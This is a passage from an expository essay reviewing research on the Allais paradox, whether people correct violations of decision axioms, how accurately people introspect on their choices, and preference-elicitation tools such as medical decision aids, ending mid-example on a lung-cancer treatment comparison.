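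This reasoning relies on the independence axiom, which requires anyone who chooses *p* over *q* also to choose "*p* with some probability, otherwise *r*" over "*q* with the same probability, otherwise *r*", whatever *r* is. Here *p* is a certain $500,000 and *q* is a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Each of Allais's gambles gives an 11% chance of getting *p* or *q* and an 89% chance of getting *r*, which is $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second. A person who follows the axiom should therefore take Gambles 1 and 3 if they prefer *p*, or Gambles 2 and 4 if they prefer *q*.

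The same conflict shows up in expected utility theory, which tells people to choose the gamble with the highest expected value, counted in utilities (*u*) rather than dollars. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that

u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.01 × u(0)

Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 implies the reverse inequality. No set of utilities satisfies both, so even unusual caution or having little use for a second million wouldn't make Savage's answers consistent with the theory.

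Savage looked at the tickets and asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

Dietrich and colleagues point out that the axiom did not determine which answer Savage should correct. He could also have kept Gamble 4 and switched to Gamble 2. He decided by taste, while looking at one particular layout of the problem. The original layout encourages people to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which seems a trivial difference. The ticket layout encourages them to compare a 1% chance of nothing with no chance at all, which seems an important one. Savage never explained why the second comparison was the right one.

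### Arguments for and against the axiom

Savage had a professional stake in his axioms, so his change of mind is weak evidence about other people. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical Allais-type problems, then showed them written arguments for and against the axiom and let them choose again. Few people revised their answers, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022).

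A test of twenty-nine people choosing between imaginary prizes is weak evidence, but Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated it with real payments and many more people. Participants again often stuck to choices that broke the axiom, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). In the first repeat, 147 people made the choices online and earned about €13 on average. Those who had broken the axiom then read Savage's argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again.

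The share of people who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after the reading, but many individuals changed their choices. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to obeying the axiom. Of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to the pattern he defended. Before the reading, the two patterns of violation were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern, and only 11 followed the opposite one, which nobody had argued for.

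Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, so the axiom has some appeal to people. But if the experimenters had shown only that argument, they would have seen violations fall by half and might have concluded that reflection makes people coherent.

### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know which rules people would accept before anyone had told them that they had broken one. They paid 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, an average of about $14 for an hour. The experiment had three stages:

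1. People saw general rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. For each rule they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which the researchers had picked because earlier experiments had found violations with them.
3. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

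Only one decision, chosen at random, counted for payment. If it was a decision to use a rule, the rule determined the person's gamble, so accepting a rule they disliked could cost them money.

Six of the rules were standard axioms. Besides independence, they were:

- Transitivity: someone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C.
- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B.
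- Dominance: if one gamble gives a better chance of beating every possible amount, choose it.
- Consistency: someone who chooses A over B once will always choose A over B.
- Branch independence: changing an outcome that two gambles share doesn't change the choice between them. The common answers to Allais's gambles break this rule directly, because the shared outcome on tickets 12–100 is all that changes.

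People might also accept rules out of politeness, or to avoid having to choose. To check, the researchers added the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must take C over A. About 85% of people accepted each real axiom, and about 11% accepted each opposite.

Accepting a rule did not help people keep it. Of those who accepted independence, 75% broke it at least once. Across all the axioms, people who had accepted a rule broke it on 30% of occasions and people who hadn't on 24%, a difference small enough to be chance. The third stage therefore had plenty of conflicts to work with, and people resolved them very differently depending on the rule:

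| Rule | People who accepted it | Conflicts | Changed the gamble choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
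| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | about 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choice, or changed a choice without removing the conflict. The percentages in the last three columns are shares of conflicts, not people, since one person could have several.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes by people's own standards, since people changed their gambles more than three times as often as they dropped the rule. This is convincing for the first three rules in the table, but much less so for independence, where people most often changed nothing.

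Some of this inaction was probably due to tiredness or confusion. People left half of the dominance conflicts alone, even though dominance was the most popular rule and few people would knowingly defend taking a worse chance of winning. Another version of the experiment charged people $1 for choosing without a rule, which produced more conflicts. In that version, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

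The opposite rules also raise doubt about why people revised their choices. People who had accepted the opposite of independence and then broken it changed their gambles to fit that rule 24% of the time, compared with 34% for the real axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online version with 500 people, and both figures were 31%. There is no good reason to follow an opposite rule, so some people were apparently changing their choices to match whatever rule they had accepted earlier.

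The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their gambles as to drop independence (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). This is some evidence against the idea that thinking harder leads people to accept the axiom, though it is only a correlation.

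### Revisions that people make without seeing a rule

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices about how much they would have to live on each year in retirement. Students received $40.25 per session whatever they chose. The researchers presented the same underlying options in seven formats, such as a decision tree or a list of each outcome's final probability, without stating any rules.

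Independence is hard to take in all at once, so the researchers divided it into six small steps. Under each step, two similar formats should get the same answer. For example, one step is that a 50% chance of a 50% chance is as good as a 25% chance. When a student answered two such formats differently, the researchers used a computer to show both and ask whether the situations were different enough to justify this. The student could then change either answer, both or neither. As a placebo, the researchers asked the same question about many pairs of answers that already agreed.

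The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later made revisions that removed 46.0% of conflicts, but changed their answers in only 1.9% of placebo cases. Conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session, compared with the 50% that random answers would give. Preference cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible number to 5.3%.

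Students began the second session with fewer conflicts than they had begun the first, even when the sums of money were different, so they had learned something general. But their revised choices were only slightly more stable than their initial ones. Among students who saw the same sums both times, 72.5% of initial choices matched across the two sessions, compared with 77.7% of revised choices. There is more than one way to remove the conflicts in a set of answers, and some students seem to have used a different one the second time.

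The students' own explanations support this. They said that 45.7% of their revisions corrected an initial mistake, and that they made another 38.4% because answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The procedure therefore helped to form some preferences as well as uncovering ones the students already had.

One kind of conflict did not become less common among students. Under one rule, a later choice should not depend on whether the person turned down a safe investment to reach it. The violation rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that regret is involved, since losing money feels worse to someone who could have had a sure thing.

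### Violations that people stand by

Herweg and colleagues built an experiment around regret. They recruited 349 people in Bonn, mostly students, and paid them about €26 each for 90 minutes. The experiment had the same three stages as Nielsen and Rehbeck's, with some changes. Herweg's team left out the opposite rules, because an ordinary axiom may look unusually sensible next to an absurd one. They called the rules "choice assistants", and they showed people all of their choices again, including those that broke no rule. For 237 participants, they displayed the gambles so that people could easily see what each option would pay in the same circumstances, which makes possible regrets obvious.

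One pair looked like this:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the dominance rule favours the first. But in the last column, the first gamble pays nothing and the second pays €30. A person who dreads getting nothing when the other choice would have paid €30 might prefer the second gamble and be able to explain why.

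The paper counts a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Of the people the researchers could classify clearly, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke at least one intentionally. But the researchers could classify fewer than half of the participants, so the 52% amounts to about 23% of all participants.

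These definitions are also uneven. A person had to go back and change a choice to count as having made a mistake. Someone who had rejected the rule at the start and broken it could count as an intentional violator by doing nothing, whether from conviction or boredom. Herweg and colleagues reply that people in the intentional group were also active, because they had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of cases, compared with 3% for mistakes. But in about 70% of intentional violations, the person's view of the rule never changed.

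In a 2024 draft of the paper, Herweg and colleagues framed the question as whether people who break the axioms would want someone rational to choose for them. The first stage tests this directly, because people who accepted a rule let it determine their choice. On average, 61% of people handed over the decision. The share was 83% for dominance and 68% for transitivity, but only 40% for branch independence, the rule that people tend to break in Allais's gambles.

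### Why the results disagree

The results differ most on branch independence. In the Ohio experiment, 82% of people accepted the rule, and when their choices broke it, they never responded by simply dropping it. In Bonn, most people rejected the rule, and 91% of the clear violations were intentional. The Ohio result on revisions comes from only 22 conflicts, but that can't explain the gap in acceptance.

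The two papers disagree partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had first accepted the rule, which excludes those most likely to break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. For example, it fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 91% to 63% for branch independence. The papers therefore partly address different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck's question is what people do when they break a rule they have accepted, while Herweg and colleagues' is how many violators accept the rule at all. A program that helps people live up to their own standards needs the answer to the first question.

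Most clear violations were still intentional when the gambles were laid out differently. Herweg and colleagues gave 112 people a plain list of prizes and chances, which hides possible regrets. None of them chose a dominated gamble, whereas 52% of the other participants had done so at least once. For the three remaining rules, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were intentional.

The timing of the explanation could also matter. Slovic and Tversky explained the axiom after people had chosen, in terms of those choices. This is easier to understand than an abstract rule, but it means an expert is telling people they may have gone wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the rules first, so that people would later be taking their own advice. But people may agree to a rule without seeing what it forbids, as someone might agree never to break a promise before thinking of hard cases. Timing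 can't fully explain the findings, because Herweg and colleagues also presented the rules first and got the opposite result.

Pressure to please the experimenter is harder to rule out. The placebos in the retirement study show that students did not change their answers just because a computer asked about them. But unlike a placebo screen, a screen that displays two conflicting answers hints that something is wrong. Students rarely said they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted, and said so slightly more often when they had left a conflict in place. Slovic and Tversky's participants mostly ignored an expert's argument, which also suggests that the pressure is weak.

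Whether people correct a violation seems to depend most on whether they can see a reason for it. They readily correct a choice that differs from their earlier answer to the same question. They correct Allais-type choices much less often, and hardly at all when avoiding regret gives them a reason. Ohio students usually corrected cycles, but most cycles in Bonn were intentional. The Bonn researchers had chosen gambles that make a cycle tempting to someone who fears regret.

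### Is coherence an improvement?

The standard argument that it is uses a money pump, a series of trades like the paid swaps that would bring Ana back to her first flat. Herweg and colleagues give three gambles that could start one:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person who fears regret may choose B over A, because A might pay €5 when B would have paid €14. They may also choose C over B, because B might pay €3 when C would have paid €9, and A over C, because C might pay €9 when A would have paid €24. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles at lower stakes, 21 of 100 people made all three choices. A trader who charged €1 a swap could move one of them from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, leaving them with the gamble they started with and €3 less.

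Savage's original preferences among Allais's gambles aren't circular, but a trader can still exploit someone who holds them in two steps. Suppose a woman with these preferences owns Gamble 3 and pays $1 to swap it for Gamble 4. The trader then reveals whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it isn't, she wins nothing and has lost $1. If it is, she now has a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Like Savage, she would rather have a certain $500,000, so she pays another $1 to swap back. Either way, she ends up with what Gamble 3 would have given her, minus the fees.

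Few people meet such a trader, and anyone who does can refuse the first offer. If the woman foresees that she will swap back, she knows that paying for Gamble 4 would leave her with Gamble 3 and less money. She can also decide in advance to keep Gamble 4 whatever the trader reveals. A money pump therefore shows that someone with incoherent preferences needs foresight or resolve to avoid a loss, not that they will suffer one. The argument is weaker still for moral judgments, such as views about who should receive a kidney, because nobody pays to swap such judgments.

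Coherent preferences can also be mistaken. The axiom allowed Savage to repair his answers by moving to either Gamble 3 or Gamble 2, but one of these might be much wiser than the other for a person with heavy debts. A student in the retirement study could have removed every conflict by always choosing the option at the top of the screen, without considering what the options offered. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this and three similar shortcuts, and about 94% of the students they could test had used none of them.

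The opposite view is that a violation is not an error if the person endorses it. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, calls behaviour rational for a person who doesn't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By that test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but the same answers are rational for someone who understands the ticket table and keeps them. The test lets people keep their own standards, but it also counts people as rational when they keep their answers because they can't follow the explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that they can't reliably separate people who reject a rule from people who don't understand it.

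Defenders of the axiom can also reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 may be a different outcome from simply getting nothing, because it includes regret. If the ticket table listed the two outcomes separately, choosing Gambles 1 and 4 would no longer break the axiom. Regret may well explain some people's choices. But if people may add any feeling to the list of outcomes, they can make any set of choices satisfy the axiom.

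A conflict is therefore best treated as a reason for the person to reconsider their answers. It shows that at least two answers rest on different considerations, such as the size of a prize in one and the fear of regret in the other, which the person may not have noticed. If one answer was a slip, correcting it is a clear gain. If the person has a reason for both answers, seeing the conflict can still help them understand what they care about, even if they change nothing. Counting the remaining conflicts would not measure this benefit.

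### What an AI system could do

None of these experiments used an AI system. Ordinary survey software showed people screens that the researchers had written in advance.

An AI system could take over most of the steps. It could explain a rule in plain language and ask the user to apply it to an example, which would help to show whether someone who rejects the rule disagrees with it or misunderstands it. It could choose questions likely to reveal conflicts in each user's answers, whereas the Ohio researchers gave everyone the same 33. Finding the conflicts takes only simple arithmetic. The system could then explain each conflict using the user's own choices, ask for the reasons behind those choices, and repeat the questions a few weeks later to see whether the revisions last.

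The arguments would need the most care. Humphrey and Kruse's participants shifted toward whichever position the text they read supported, so a system that argues only for coherence will probably make users' choices more coherent whether or not they have understood the arguments. The system could also present the case for breaking a rule, and include placebo questions and an occasional absurd rule to check whether users would agree to anything.

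## How accurately people know what drives their choices

Model feedback can improve a person's introspection only if she is wrong about herself, as Ana seemed to be about daylight and her commute. People could learn a good deal from fitted models if errors as large as hers are common. If such errors are rare, most feedback will repeat what people already know, and any mistakes in the model could leave them worse informed.

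### The claim that people guess at their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for their reasons, they pick a plausible cause based on general theories about why people behave as they do. Their answer will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, but a stranger with the same theories could have given the same answer.

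One experiment they discuss, by Valins and Ray, gave people who were afraid of snakes false feedback about their heartbeat. The participants watched slides while hearing what sounded like their own heartbeat, which sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but not when a snake appeared. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than did people who knew the sounds were meaningless, yet they did not describe themselves as less afraid. In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write moved towards the essay's position. They said they had held this new opinion a week earlier, although they had recorded the old one at the time.

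Much of this evidence comes from groups that behaved differently but described themselves in the same way, so it reveals little about how well any one person's account fits their own behaviour. Only three investigators gave Nisbett and Wilson the individual correlations they requested, and all were close to zero. The experimenters had also disguised the influences they were studying. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. A man may not know that a fake heartbeat made him braver but still know that he is weighing his fear against his wish to finish the experiment.

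### Comparing a hundred choices with the chooser's account

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested self-knowledge with more ordinary choices. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States. Three of the studies measured how well people could describe their own choices, in four steps:

1. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing, and those who chose films later had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.
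2. They reported how much each attribute had mattered, from not at all to completely determining their choices. They also said whether they had used each of three shortcuts.
3. The researchers fitted models to the choices, using the logistic choice model to connect weights to choices. They estimated each person's weights and decision rule, meaning the combination of shortcuts, if any, that the person used.
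4. They compared the fitted weights and rule with what the person had reported.

The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to describe it.

Ana's first pair of flats illustrates the shortcuts. Flat A scores 0.4 higher for light, and flat B scores 0.6 higher for commute.

| Rule | How Ana would compare the flats | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
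| No shortcut | 3 × 0.4 for A's extra light, minus 1 × 0.6 for B's better commute | A |
| One attribute only | A has more light | A |
| Equal weights | 0.4 for A's extra light, minus 0.6 for B's better commute | B |
| Ignore the margins | A wins on light (3 points), B wins on commute (1 point) | A |

Three of the four rules give the same answer here, so one choice isn't enough to tell which rule she used. Some shortcuts can also be combined, bringing the total to six possible rules. When Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers whose rules they knew, it identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

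Only 40% of these participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone does, so they could have misjudged people who correctly described using a shortcut.

### How close people came

Morris and colleagues computed the correlation between each person's reported weights and the fitted ones, then averaged across people. A correlation of 1 means the two rise exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers ran the homes study twice, first giving everyone the same pairs and then generating new pairs for each person.

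| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three heaviest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported the full decision rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Most people who relied on one attribute could name it, which was enough to give them a perfect correlation. This raised the averages only slightly, since the correlations were still high when these people were excluded.

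People were less accurate about their decision rule. Only a third to a half got every shortcut right, though that is clearly better than the 17% expected from guessing.

The average correlation in the homes studies was higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict it. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32. The specialists' mean prediction for the decision rule, 36%, was almost exactly right.

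The studies' exclusions may make people look more accurate than they are. Each study began with 300 people, and the researchers excluded about a fifth of them for reasons such as inattention, failed comprehension questions or contradictory answers about whether an attribute made an option better or worse. Some of those people may just have been bad at describing their preferences.

Correlations can also hide large errors. Suppose Ana's fitted weights for light, commute and storage are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and she reports 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet she thinks light matters one and a half times as much as storage when it matters nine times as much. Her average error is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the studies, the average error was about 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, so some mistakes of this kind are possible.

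### Introspection or inference

Accurate reports don't prove that people can introspect. Someone who has just picked the larger home 90 times could infer from her choices that size matters to her, just as an observer could.

Morris and colleagues therefore recruited observers for the other two studies. Each observer went through one earlier participant's 100 choices, clicking the option that person had picked each time, and then answered the same questions about that person's choices. Observers earned more for accurate answers, but the original participants did not. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the original participants.

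This gap is a problem for Nisbett and Wilson's account. If people only apply shared theories to their own behaviour, a well-paid observer with the same information should be just as accurate. The high accuracy alone would fit their account, because a table of nine attributes makes every influence noticeable and plausible.

People might have an advantage over observers even without introspecting, because they know things about themselves that observers don't. A woman who remembers hating a cramped flat could infer that she cares about size. If this explained the gap, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have been more accurate, and so should observers who were demographically similar to the person they watched. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern. They think introspection is the more likely explanation, but acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the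 alternatives.

### What is left for feedback to correct

For simple choices with clearly listed attributes, most people don't need a program to tell them what they care about. Feedback is more useful for showing them how they decide. A renter may believe she weighs several features when she actually chooses by price alone, and she could miss a good home as a result. People are also less accurate about what drives their choices of films than of homes, perhaps because good dialogue often comes with a good plot, which makes it harder to tell which one mattered to them.

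People's accuracy about what drove their choices varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither their reasoning ability nor their own ratings of their insight predicted it. A program therefore has to find the people who need feedback by eliciting their choices and comparing them with their self-descriptions, rather than by using a questionnaire.

A mismatch can also come from errors in the model, which is why Morris and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as a lower bound. The models assume, for example, that a person's weights stay the same for all 100 choices and that attributes don't interact. If people received feedback based on these models, such errors would lead to false corrections. Ana may care about a balcony only when a flat gets sun, and if the model leaves this out, she could get feedback that balconies matter little to her.

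Timing also matters, because Ana described herself before she saw any flats, while these participants did so after 100 choices. Some of their accuracy may have come from making the choices, since observers learned a good deal just from watching those choices. If so, answering a program's questions could improve people's self-knowledge before they see any model. Morris and colleagues didn't ask for weights beforehand, so their results can't show whether making the choices improved accuracy.

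### Choices that affect other people

None of these studies involved moral choices. People rarely have a reason to hide from themselves that they like large kitchens, but a landlord who favours tenants of his own ethnicity may not want to know it, or may not want to admit it. Moral situations also seldom come with a table of relevant features, and Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of an influence when nobody has listed it for them.

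Researchers have used a similar method to study generosity. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) compared how much 2,191 people said they wanted various outcomes, including ones that benefited others, with how much their choices implied they wanted them. The reports correlated strongly with the choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences. They also changed appropriately when the experimenters shifted people's preferences. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misstate how much they cared about others.

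Memory can add to this distortion. In five experiments with 3,190 people, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues found that participants tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when they were paid to recall accurately (*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*).

Feedback might therefore correct more errors about moral choices than about choices between homes, unless people resist it as critics expect them to resist AI moral advisors. But generosity is only one part of morality. Knowing how much one wants to help a charity is different from knowing why one thinks a particular patient should receive a kidney. Research on kidney allocation has tested random feedback on such choices.

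### Accepting a false account

People sometimes accept false information about their own choices. In choice-blindness experiments, a person picks the more attractive of two faces, then the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs and asks the person to explain the choice. In the original study, participants did not notice most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. An invented explanation given in good faith is called a confabulation. Other researchers have found the same effect with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

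*People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) used brain recordings to study when this happens. Thirty people looked at a face and a spiral overlaid on each other and chose one to focus on. The two images pulsed in opposite rhythms, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which one was getting more attention. A cue then showed participants which image they had supposedly chosen. The cue matched the choice decoded from the recordings 75% of the time and contradicted it the other 25%, and participants were warned that some cues would be false. They then reported their choice and their confidence in it.

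Reports matched the decoded choice 71% of the time after true cues and 57% after false ones. After false cues, confident reports matched less often than unconfident ones (46% versus 66%), the reverse of the usual link between confidence and accuracy. People were most likely to go along with a false cue when the brain signal for their original choice was weak and unsteady.

Some of these apparent confabulations may be decoding errors. In training, when the researchers told people which image to watch, the decoder identified it only 78% of the time. If it performed as well in the main experiment, even people with perfect self-knowledge would have disagreed with it on about 22% of trials. Up to half of the apparent confabulations could therefore be correct reports, in which the "false" cue was true and the person had good reason to feel confident. Rebouillat and colleagues checked for this and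 found that the signal was no stronger when the decoder was right than when it was wrong. The check helps, but the finding about confidence is still less secure than the gap between 71% and 57%, because decoding errors should affect reports after both kinds of cue equally.

The experiment concerned which image people had just looked at, not what they valued. If preferences work in a similar way, people would be most easily persuaded by a program's feedback when it is least reliable. Someone with a weak preference will choose inconsistently, so the program will estimate her weights poorly, and she will have little sense of her own preference to compare with the estimate.

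Apparent expertise may increase the risk. Rebouillat and colleagues cite a study in which people noticed more of the swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or the computer appeared to malfunction. A polished AI report would have the opposite effect, so the system should at least tell users how uncertain its estimates are.

### Feedback from self-tracking

Psychologists already give people summaries of their own data. In ecological momentary assessment, a phone asks someone several times a day how they feel and what they are doing. A few weeks later they see, for example, their average mood at home and at work. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*, identify four assumptions behind this practice:

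1. People's memories give a skewed picture of their experiences.
2. Reports made in the moment capture those experiences well, and later questionnaires do not.
3. When the two kinds of report disagree, the reason is a real difference between experience and memory.
4. Seeing a summary of the momentary reports brings a person's overall view closer to what happened.

In experiments, people who rate an unpleasant episode afterwards often seem to average its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose Ana rates the unpleasantness of her commute at five points as 2, 2, 2, 9 and 5. The average is 4, but the average of the worst and last ratings is 7. An app could show her that her commute is milder than she remembers.

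Her memory could still be right about what matters, because a single frightening moment on a crowded platform may be a good reason to move house. Leertouwer and colleagues argue that both records are valuable, because people use their remembered evaluations to understand their lives and plan ahead.

They also find that studies of this feedback never ask people for their own summary of the experiences it covers. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether the feedback corrected a mistake or told people something they already knew.

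Preference models rely on similar assumptions. They assume that people's descriptions of how they choose differ from their actual choices, which is only partly true when people choose homes. They also assume that the fitted weights capture those choices, and that any gap between description and choice is the person's error. Whether these two assumptions hold depends on the model. Finally, they assume that seeing the weights will reduce the gap.

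### Training people to introspect

Another approach is to teach people to observe their own thinking rather than give them a description of themselves. Morris (2025) proposes this in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, drawing on an experiment in which people concentrating on a visual task failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Morris suggests that people also miss some of their own mental events because their attention is elsewhere, and calls this internal inattentional blindness.

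Someone judging how common homicide is may go by how easily examples come to mind. She could perhaps learn to notice that she is doing this, but she probably could not learn to observe lower-level processes, such as how her memory retrieves each example or how her visual system computes depth.

Telling people to look inward is unlikely to be enough to show them what drives their choices. The mental events involved are faint and may last only a fraction of a second, and people have to observe them while making the decision. People also tend to explain themselves when they mean to observe, and may avoid discoveries they dislike. Morris thinks training would have to address all these difficulties, perhaps through meditation, guided interviews or immediate feedback on how well people are directing their attention.

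The existing evidence is indirect. Therapists and meditation teachers often report that clients become more aware of their thoughts, but they rarely check this against objective measures. In one experiment Morris describes, people made visual judgments, rated their confidence, and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their ratings became more accurate, even in a later memory task. This shows that feedback can improve people's sense of whether an answer is right, which is different from knowing what produced it.

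Research on meditation doesn't settle the question either. *Reducing Choice-Blindness* compared experienced meditators with non-meditators on 15 choices between faces, and the meditators were more likely to notice when the face they chose had been swapped. But people who take up meditation may already differ from others, and noticing a swap may only require a good memory for faces. *The Mindfulness Internal Attention (MIA) Framework*, a 2026 review, calls the findings "surprisingly mixed" after two decades of research on whether mindfulness works through attention.

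Morris proposes a more direct test. Researchers would train people, have them make choices such as those between homes, and check whether the weights they report match the weights fitted to their choices better than before. Observers would receive the same training. If people improved at describing themselves more than observers improved at describing them, better guessing would be unlikely to explain the difference. No such trial with human participants appears to have been published.

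Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to imitate the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each with random weights for five attributes. For example, the models learned to choose condos as "Macbeth" would, but never saw Macbeth's weights. When the models were asked for the weights, their answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights their choices implied. After further training on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. This training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had deliberately taught them.

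People might improve in the same way: after seeing fitted weights for several kinds of choice, they might more accurately describe a kind they had received no feedback on. But each round of training gave the models 50 correct answers and adjusted their parameters to fit those answers. Someone who sees one set of fitted weights for her taste in flats gets a single example, which may be wrong.

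## Tools that help patients work out what matters to them

Medicine has produced the most randomised evidence on eliciting people's preferences and showing them the results. Many medical choices have no option that is best for everyone, because patients differ in how much they mind each drawback. Decision aids, booklets or websites that explain the options, therefore often include a values clarification exercise to help patients work out which features of the choice matter to them. Researchers have run randomised trials of these exercises since at least 1988, mostly using paper forms, conversations or ordinary software.

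### From a patient's answers to a treatment

Suppose Ana's father has early-stage lung cancer, and his doctor offers him surgery or precisely aimed radiotherapy. His chance of survival is about the same with either. Surgery would give him more certainty that the cancer is gone, but radiotherapy would disrupt his life less in the short term.

A simple exercise would ask a patient to rate the importance of each feature of a treatment from 0 to 10, but people can rate everything highly. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 family-practice patients, found a median rating of 10 out of 10 for both living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible. Those ratings don't help a doctor when a treatment would prolong both a patient's life and their pain.

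Adaptive conjoint analysis makes people choose between such aims. The program shows the patient two imaginary treatments, each with several features, and he marks how strongly he prefers one. The program then updates its estimate of how much each feature matters to him and uses it to build a new pair that he should find almost equally good.

Suppose the program's starting estimate is that high certainty and mild side effects are each worth 40 points to Ana's father, and a quick recovery 20. It asks him to choose between high certainty with severe side effects and low certainty with mild ones. The options tie on points, but he clearly prefers the first, so the program raises high certainty to 50 points and lowers mild side effects to 30. It then asks him to choose between high certainty alone and mild side effects with a quick recovery, which now tie at 50 points. His answer helps show whether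 the two smaller benefits together outweigh the larger one. After a dozen or so pairs, the program shows him how much each feature counted in his answers.

Multicriteria decision analysis goes on to compare the real treatments. It multiplies each weight by a score for how well a treatment does on that feature, adds up the results and ranks the options. The weights can come from ratings, points or a conjoint exercise, and the scores should come from medical evidence. These scores are invented:

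| Feature | His weight | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the cancer is gone | 50 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mild side effects | 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Quick recovery | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 63 | 67 |

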